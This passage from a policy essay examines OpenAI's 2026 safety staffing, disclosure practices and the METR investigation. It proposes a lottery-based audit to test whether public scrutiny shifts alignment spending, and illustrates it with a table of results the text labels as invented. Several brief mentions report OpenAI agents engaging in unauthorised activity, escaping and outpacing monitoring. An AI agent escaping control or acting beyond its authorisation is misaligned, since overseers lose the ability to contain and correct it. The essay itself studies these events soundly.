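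OpenAI's decision to hire Scandinaro is a counter-example. By February 2026 the press had reported, or was about to report, the end of three OpenAI safety teams, and the company still put a new leader in charge of a dedicated team. It also moved people towards safety after the breach, and gave safety and alignment experiments priority when it transferred work to its more secure systems. Giving those experiments priority protected alignment research in a way outsiders could easily have missed, because restarting an experiment two weeks earlier in effect gives the researcher more computing power.

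### Restricting what staff and publications reveal

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. In a letter reported by ABC News, they said they feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had chilled a culture in which people spoke freely about safety. The complaint implies that staff had been fairly free to disagree before.

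Even earlier, the scope of METR's investigation had at times caused friction inside OpenAI, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal in the article that Hindustan Times reprinted. Mia Glaese, who oversees research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Both concerns were legitimate, and OpenAI let a limited investigation go ahead. But the public received only a broad summary of the separate summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, CNA reported.

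In these months OpenAI also published extracts from its agents' reasoning and a timeline showing how early its staff had seen warning signs. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It even published Pachocki's admission that monitoring was getting less reliable, which a company determined to hide its problems would not have done.

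In August The Next Web proposed judging OpenAI's openness by whether the company announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI announced its September pause within days, but the public learned about the shelved model from The Wall Street Journal. California has since used OpenAI's safety publications against it in court, so the company's 2027 reports will be a harder test of its openness than its 2026 reports.

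A company that is open about incidents may not be open about resources. It can describe in detail how its agents escaped without disclosing how many people work on preventing escapes. Employees are still the most likely source of that information, so a policy that makes them afraid to speak can do more to hide a cut than one that restricts research papers.

### A study that could separate the causes

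Researchers could learn much more from audited spending than from announcements. An auditor would collect each company's quarterly staff numbers and computing power and divide them into fixed categories, such as long-term alignment research, alignment training for current models, dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, security and product safety. The auditor would have to define these categories, because otherwise a company could relabel its monitoring as alignment research and report an increase.

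The figures on alignment spending should begin well before any law requires their publication, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the law had changed anything. Auditors might be able to reconstruct earlier years from payrolls and from records of which projects used which chips.

Existing laws are a poor test of whether scrutiny changes alignment spending. California's SB 53 reached the largest developers at the same time and does not require them to disclose spending. A law that phased in publication would be a better test. Suppose an auditor measures alignment spending at eight companies in the same way, and a lottery picks four whose figures become public in the first year. The other four companies' figures stay confidential for another year. Researchers would then subtract the change in the confidential group from the change in the published group. The table shows invented results,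 as average shares of R&D computing power.

| Companies and category | Before | After one year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published at once, all safety work | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| Published a year later, all safety work | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Published at once, long-term alignment research | 3% | 2% | −1 point |
| Published a year later, long-term alignment research | 3% | 3% | 0 |

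In this example, publication raised total safety work by 2 points (4 − 2) and lowered long-term alignment research by 1 point (−1 − 0). The breakdown by category would show that companies had moved effort from research to more visible work, but a reporter who saw only the totals would call the law a success.

Choosing companies by lottery makes even a sample of eight informative. There are 70 ways to choose four companies out of eight, so if publication had no effect, the four chosen companies would have the four largest increases only about 1.4% of the time. With two companies chosen out of four, the equivalent result would happen by chance one time in six, which is too often to be convincing.

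A breach at one company could still distort the result, so the auditor should also record incidents, lawsuits, funding rounds and major launches. A breach should mainly raise spending on monitoring and security, as in 2026. If spending on long-term alignment research rose at the companies with published figures and stayed flat at the others, scrutiny would be the better explanation. If legislators refused to hold a lottery, researchers could compare companies above and below a revenue threshold, but a company with $5 billion in revenue differs from one with $300 million in many ways besides its legal duties. Companies waiting their turn might also raise their spending in advance, which would make the effect of publication look smaller than it was.

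Spending figures would not show the cuts that executives considered but rejected. The auditor could keep a confidential count of proposals to reduce alignment staff or computing power, including those that managers dropped, and ask the people involved why they dropped them. Some executives would stop writing such proposals down. But Graham and colleagues got hundreds of financial executives to admit that they would sacrifice value to keep earnings smooth, so a survey that protected respondents might get honest answers about alignment budgets too.
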